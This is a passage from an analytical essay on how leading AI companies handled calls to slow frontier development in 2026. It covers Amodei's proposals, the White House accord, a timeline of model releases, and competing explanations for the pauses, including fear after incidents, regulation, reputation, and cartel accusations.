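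Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments would seek agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed only to the first step. Without outside evaluators, nobody could tell whether a rival had kept a promise to slow down, though the evaluators don't slow development themselves.

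The other chief executives endorsed the essay without promising any particular speed. Business Standard reports that Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised the same access for evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis called the essay the right path forward and linked it to his earlier proposal for an industry body that would test models before release and might one day coordinate a slowdown. Altman later wrote that pacing means moving more slowly than would otherwise be possible, and that companies needn't wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law before starting work on safety assurance.

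On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, represented by Brockman, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to make sure problems are fixed.

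None of those four measures limits how fast a company may go, so under Gan's model the accord would not slow the race. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and they could later use those meetings to negotiate a common pace if competition law allows it.

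### Releases in the same months

The companies kept releasing models throughout this period.

| 2026 | Slowing down | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI holds back its largest run until the 28th; Anthropic has some training on pause | |
| September | Amodei's essay on the 12th; OpenAI halts frontier training | GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd, Claude Opus 5.5 on the 22nd, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the 28th |
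| October | OpenAI resumes training on the 1st | Claude Haiku 5.5 on the 7th, the first Gemini 4 models from mid-month |
| November | Anthropic announces its six-week delay on the 30th | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the 9th, Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th |

Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's essay. Three days after OpenAI released Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, Axios reported. ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites The Washington Post's observation that the leading companies had kept releasing advanced models despite their calls to slow down.

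These releases show that the companies hadn't stopped competing, but they don't show that the pauses had no effect. A model released in September had finished most of its training before then, and a delay to pretraining in November can affect only later models. If Anthropic's delay was real and nothing made up for it, its next generation should arrive about six weeks later than it otherwise would have. Outsiders won't be able to observe this, because Anthropic never published the original release date.

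### Fear, security, regulation or reputation

Fear after an incident best explains OpenAI's two pauses. Both followed a specific failure, applied mainly to the kind of work that had failed, and ended once OpenAI was satisfied with its repairs, much like NASA's halt after the Apollo 1 fire. OpenAI also paused even though its closest rival apparently would not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic claimed, the day after OpenAI's announcement, that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. So a frightened developer can stop some of its work for a few weeks even when a rival is level with it. We can't tell from the dates whether OpenAI feared losing control of its models, lawsuits or more bad publicity.

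Such fear doesn't explain everything. Anthropic asked for a joint slowdown more than six weeks before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The employees' statement came out only a week after the disclosure, but its organisers had probably begun earlier, since a week is little time to agree on a text and collect more than 1,200 signatures. Amodei denies that any incident caused the six-week delay.

A secure position could explain Anthropic's conduct with Mythos, when it led by several months and could give up some of that lead. It explains the six-week delay less well, because by November Amodei was describing the American developers as close together. The money from Anthropic's share sale can't have prompted that delay. Tech Trenches points out that the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October already mentioned a recent decision to delay pretraining by more than a month, and the shares began trading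 on 19 November. But Anthropic was well funded before the sale. It had raised $65 billion in May and could expect a good deal more.

Google does not fit this explanation well. Its search business makes its finances more secure than those of OpenAI or Anthropic, and Hassabis had endorsed pacing, yet it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Financial security seems to make a delay affordable without giving a developer any reason to delay.

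OpenAI and Anthropic had good reason to expect government intervention. That summer, as Nolan reports, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. By holding back a dangerous model itself, a company may hope to avoid less predictable intervention by officials. That hope could have contributed to the caution over Astra, but it does not explain the later pauses well. The week OpenAI stopped training for the second time, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Anthropic announced its delay two months after an accord that carried no penalties.

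Anthropic also asked for a much stricter rule than its own. It waits 14 days before using a new model to develop the next, and Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The request fits a company under competitive pressure better than one trying to avoid regulation, because a delay is much less of a disadvantage when rivals must wait too. Fourteen days may be roughly as long as Anthropic is willing to wait alone, and 60 to 90 days as long as it would accept under a common rule. OpenAI's record on regulation is more mixed. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed out in September that the company had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

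Reputation explains the timing of Anthropic's publicity about its delay better than it explains the delay itself. In October the company included the delay among the risks it had to disclose to investors. Eleven days after the stock market listing, Amodei presented it as an example for others to follow. A false statement in the prospectus could have brought legal trouble, so the decision to delay was probably genuine. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason, so we can't infer from the rise what investors thought of the delay.

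A delay can be sincere even when the developer is concerned for its reputation. Amodei says openly that Anthropic's strategy relies on this concern. The company asks new employees to tell the employers they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and finds that those employers then take more interest in the practice. If this works, publicity spreads one developer's caution to others. Publicity also rewards visible restraint, and a six-week delay accompanied by an essay attracted more attention than the four months for which Anthropic held Mythos back.

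*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists two less flattering possibilities. The developers might have wanted to cut spending before selling shares, or they might have run out of computing power. Either could help explain why OpenAI held back its largest run. But a shortage of money or chips wouldn't lead a company to stop the particular projects in which models could run code or reach the internet, and then move safety research to the new, more secure systems first.

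### A cartel or a gesture

Some critics think the leading companies want to slow down to protect themselves from competition. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark and Amodei were sincere in their concern. International Business Times reported that, after Amodei's September essay, critics called the agreement among the chief executives a cartel. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objected in November that regulating developers with large legal teams would let them write the rules and shut others out. Le Pogam also thought Amodei had paid too little attention to who would control the regulators.

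A cartel restricts what its members sell to charge more. There was little sign of that by the end of November. The companies were still releasing models rapidly, and Anthropic said that Claude Haiku 5.5 cost about 75 percent less to run than the previous version. A speed limit that applied only to the leaders would also help their followers catch up. Le Pogam's worry is more plausible for costly audits and licences, which a start-up would have to pay for as soon as it approached the frontier. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by having the government pay for smaller companies' audits.

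Other critics see the delay as a gesture. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because Anthropic decides what counts as capabilities research and what counts as exempt safety research. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic wants to be in front so that others will copy its safety practices, but its lead also makes them go faster. Amodei admits this tension and replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

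Outsiders can't yet tell whether the six-week delay was a sacrifice, but Anthropic could make that easier. It has begun working with embedded evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. If these evaluators could see the original training schedule, they could confirm when pretraining was due to start, when it started, and how the company used its computing power in the meantime.
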